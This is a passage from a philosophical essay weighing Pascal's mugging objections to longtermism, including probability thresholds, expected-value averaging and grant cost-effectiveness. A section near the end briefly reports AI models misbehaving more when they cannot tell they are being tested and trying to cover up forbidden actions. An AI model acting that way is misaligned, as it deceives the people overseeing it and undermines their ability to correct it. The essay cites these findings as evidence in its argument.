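Thorstad's first objection to the gambit is that anyone can use it. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and a future dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time. If we gave each a 1% chance, they would dominate our calculations too. We could counter with a benevolent dictator named Darryl, but then each side would go on naming possibilities forever. Thorstad thinks the sensible answer is to argue that the carols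 and the dictator are implausible, and he wants defenders of the time of perils to argue about plausibility too.

His second objection is that most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can have a 1% chance each, and there are countless ways the next billion years could go. He would readily put the time of carols below 10<sup>-100</sup>. The strongest form of the time of perils also requires that the risk be perhaps 10% to 20% this century, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that this combination has a 1% chance.

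David Mathers, commenting on the post, thought the comparison with carols unfair because there are many more ways for the risk to fall and stay low than for everyone to end up listening to carols. People also want to survive and will probably keep trying to make themselves safer, whereas hardly anyone wants the carols. These seem good reasons to think the time of perils far more likely than the carol scenario. They are the kind of argument Thorstad was asking for, but we can't tell from them whether the probability of the time of perils is closer to 1% or to one in a million.

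### Eight claims at 1%

The gambit can work if defenders use it only once. Thorstad grants in his forum comment that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would, on many assumptions, make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. He objects to using the gambit against every criticism.

He calls his approach "shedding zeroes". Suppose someone thinks the best way to protect the far future does 10<sup>15</sup> times as much good as the best way to help people today. If they give the time of perils a 1 in 100,000 chance, the advantage falls to 10<sup>10</sup>. They may lose another zero by admitting that their moral theory might be wrong, and another by admitting that the future they save might be a bad one. Enough of these doubts together could defeat the argument, even though no single one does.

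Repeated doubts also make the odds themselves tiny. If a project's payoff requires eight independent claims to be true, and each has a 1% chance, the probability that all of them are true is

0.01<sup>8</sup> = 10<sup>-16</sup>

These are the odds that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger, although a 1% chance sounds respectable each time.

They also fall below one of the lowest cutoffs anyone has proposed. Monton, who defends ignoring very small probabilities in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, sets his threshold at 5 × 10<sup>-16</sup>, or one in 2 quadrillion. According to Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Monton thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignored. Multiplying seven claims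 at 1% each gives a probability above Monton's threshold but 10 billion times smaller than Buffon's.

The multiplication is only right if the claims are independent, and claims about the future often aren't. If AI makes humanity permanently safe, for example, it may also make space travel easy. If the first of the eight claims has a 1% chance, but each of the others has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the probability of all eight is about one in 13,000, which is far above Monton's threshold. The result will also be too low if the payoff doesn't depend on every claim. Bentham's Bulldog counts only two main doubts about whether humanity would survive for long after avoiding a catastrophe. Multiplying by 10% for each reduces the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the starting figure is 10<sup>52</sup>.

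Some of the doubts on Thorstad's list also concern morality or decision theory. It isn't clear that we should multiply a 1% chance that a moral theory is correct by the chance that an asteroid hits us and compare the product with a threshold designed for the probabilities of events.

People who don't dismiss probabilities below some threshold may accept odds of one in 10<sup>16</sup>, because that chance of saving 10<sup>52</sup> lives is still worth 10<sup>36</sup> lives in expectation. But if the future holds 10<sup>14</sup> people, as in the cautious estimate by Greaves and colleagues, the same chance is worth only a hundredth of a life. Conceding such low odds therefore weakens the case least for people who already accept the largest estimates of the future population.

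The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a version of Monton's rule that considers many people's contributions together. This version still supports spending on AI safety, because the estimated effect of $1 billion is far above any plausible threshold. But suppose the best organisations already have all the money they can use, and the next $4,000 would go to an independent researcher who reduces the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>20</sup>. With 10<sup>24</sup> future people at stake, the grant would save 10,000 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on bed nets would save about one. The essay favours buying the bed nets, because it treats the researcher's chance of preventing extinction as small enough to ignore.

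### Averaging over models

Thorstad's other main example of the gambit was a post by Richard Chappell, who replied that Thorstad had misread it. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) warns against calculating an action's value from only the most likely model of the future. He says that someone unsure which model is right should calculate the value under each one, multiply it by that model's probability, and add the results.

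Suppose you are 99% confident in a model where preventing extinction saves 10 billion lives, and give a 1% chance to one where it saves 10 quadrillion. The expected number is

(0.99 × 10<sup>10</sup>) + (0.01 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>14</sup>

The model you are almost certain is correct contributes only about 1/10,000 of the total. Even if the future will probably be short, it could be a mistake to ignore the chance that it will be long.

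Thorstad argued that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", and treated this as a reason to doubt that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. Chappell thinks Thorstad overlooked how weak this reason is for someone who maximises expected value, since a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true is also probably false. He is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad's own concession about a one-in-a-million chance supports Chappell's point. Thorstad answered that academic readers already understand expected value, and that he prefers to let them choose their own probabilities.

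Chappell also says that his 1% was an illustration for readers who already find the hypothesis credible, not an attempt to establish a probability. This is a fair defence of his post, but it limits what the post can show. He adds in a footnote that he gives Pascalian muggers a vanishingly small probability, and that anyone may do the same with a claim they sincerely think deserves it. We can't determine by averaging over models which claims deserve 1% and which deserve almost nothing. We need another test for that, such as Chappell's own question of whether any evidence supports the odds.

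Bentham's Bulldog uses the averaging argument to answer the objection that the probability of a large future falls in proportion to its size, so that enormous futures add little to the total. The blogger replies that we can't be certain of this, and that even a small chance of its being wrong makes the expected stakes vast again. But by the same reasoning, Pascal has to hand over his wallet if he allows any fixed chance that the mugger's odds don't fall as the promise grows. The argument therefore can't show that AI risk work is different from the mugging.

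Chappell's reply about the burden of proof is stronger. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis should start with a very low probability, and that its defenders must then argue for a higher one. Chappell objects that this treats Thorstad's own starting point as the neutral one. He also finds some of Thorstad's assumptions implausible, especially what he takes to be Thorstad's confidence that nobody will settle other star systems within 2,000 years. Anyone who wants to change another person's mind has to offer an argument, including a sceptic who wants believers to lower their estimates.

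A reader of Chappell's post tried to show that believers can seem as overconfident as sceptics. A person who gives humanity a good chance of lasting for millions of years has to think that the risk in some distant century will be extremely small, which also sounds overconfident. The reader later withdrew the objection, after realising that the risk only has to fall gradually. Suppose it is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving *N* centuries is then

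1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *N*/(*N* + 1) = 1/(*N* + 1)

Adding these chances for every *N* gives the expected number of centuries, and the total grows without limit.

The total grows extremely slowly, so the reader may have given up too soon. If the Earth becomes uninhabitable after a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the total is only about 16 centuries. A gradual fall in the risk therefore doesn't make the future enormously valuable unless later centuries are far more valuable than ours or never end. A sudden and lasting fall adds much more, since even a 1% chance of 10 million safe centuries is worth 100,000 centuries in expectation. The largest estimates therefore still depend on the strong form of the hypothesis, which Thorstad finds very doubtful.

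### Inconvenient conclusions

Sceptics can also avoid an argument about evidence by calling a conclusion Pascalian. In *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, Bentham's Bulldog complains that people use the label to dismiss any unwelcome conclusion involving large numbers. The blogger had argued that if there is a 10% chance that insects feel intense pain, they probably account for nearly all expected intense pain. Many readers called this a Pascal's mugging. But 10% is not a tiny probability. If we could ignore a risk that large, it would be fine to play Russian roulette with a ten-chamber gun. There also really are about 10<sup>18</sup> insects, whereas nobody knows whether the mugger's reward exists.

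Bentham's Bulldog also notes that nobody accuses people of making a Pascal's wager when they worry that the war in Ukraine could lead to nuclear war. People tend to make the accusation when a conclusion would require them to change how they live. This is one person's impression, but readers can use it to check their own reasoning. The blogger suggests that anyone who dismisses a risk above about one in 10,000 as a mugging should reconsider.

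The complaint applies well to someone who ignores a 5% chance of catastrophe because the number of possible victims is large. It is a much weaker defence of the blogger's own argument from a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unimaginably large population, or from the possibility of infinitely many happy minds. One commenter on that argument pointed out that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable, then every action is infinitely valuable, because none reduces the chance to zero.

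### A catastrophe soon and a vast future

Much of this dispute confuses the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive with the claim that preventing it would secure an astronomically valuable future. Thorstad doubts both, but *High risk, low reward* argues only against the second. It assumes a 20% risk this century for the sake of argument, and shows that such a high risk makes a vast future harder to reach.

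The evidence for the first claim is partly expert opinion, including the surveys and Christiano's November 2026 warnings, and partly behaviour that researchers have observed in AI systems. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when it was less able to recognise that it was being tested. Lindsey's December 2026 announcement also mentions earlier cases in which models tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Both findings make it easier to believe that a more capable system could deceive the people in charge of it.

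These findings don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The systems would also have to become powerful enough to do enormous damage, and people would have to fail to stop them. Suppose a sceptic gave an AI catastrophe one chance in 10,000 before seeing the findings, and thinks they are ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic's probability should rise to about one in 1,000, which is still 50 times lower than the surveyed researchers' median of 5%. The findings are hard to reconcile with complete confidence that AI systems will do as they are told, but people who accept them can still disagree about whether the probability is closer to 0.1% or 10%.

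The second claim lacks comparable evidence. Researchers can test whether an AI model hides what it has done, but not whether a civilisation will remain safe for a million years. The case for a vast future depends on arguments such as Shulman's about what advanced technology would make possible. Those arguments may deserve more than a negligible probability, but experiments on today's AI systems do very little to support them.

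If the funder's grant is meant to protect people alive now, the case for it needs only the first claim. Thorstad acknowledges that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for their sake alone, and that his argument would do little to challenge such work. Shulman and Thornley likewise defend government spending to prevent catastrophes without relying on longtermism. The case for the grant then doesn't depend on the risk falling after this century or on anyone settling other star systems. But the catastrophe must come soon enough to harm people now alive, and the grant must make a difference to it.

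Giving up the vast future leaves the funder with very little room for error, however. The grant has to save at least 500 lives in expectation to match the safe one. If $1 million removes one part in 100,000 of the risk, as an even division of Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the baseline risk must be at least

500 ÷ (8,000,000,000 × 0.00001) = 0.00625

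or about 0.6%. At the surveyed median of 5%, the grant saves 4,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as the safe grant. If the funder then allows for one more necessary claim with a 10% chance of being true, the figure falls to 400 and the safe grant is better. An argument that starts with 10<sup>52</sup> lives can survive many such doubts, but this one has less than a single zero to lose.
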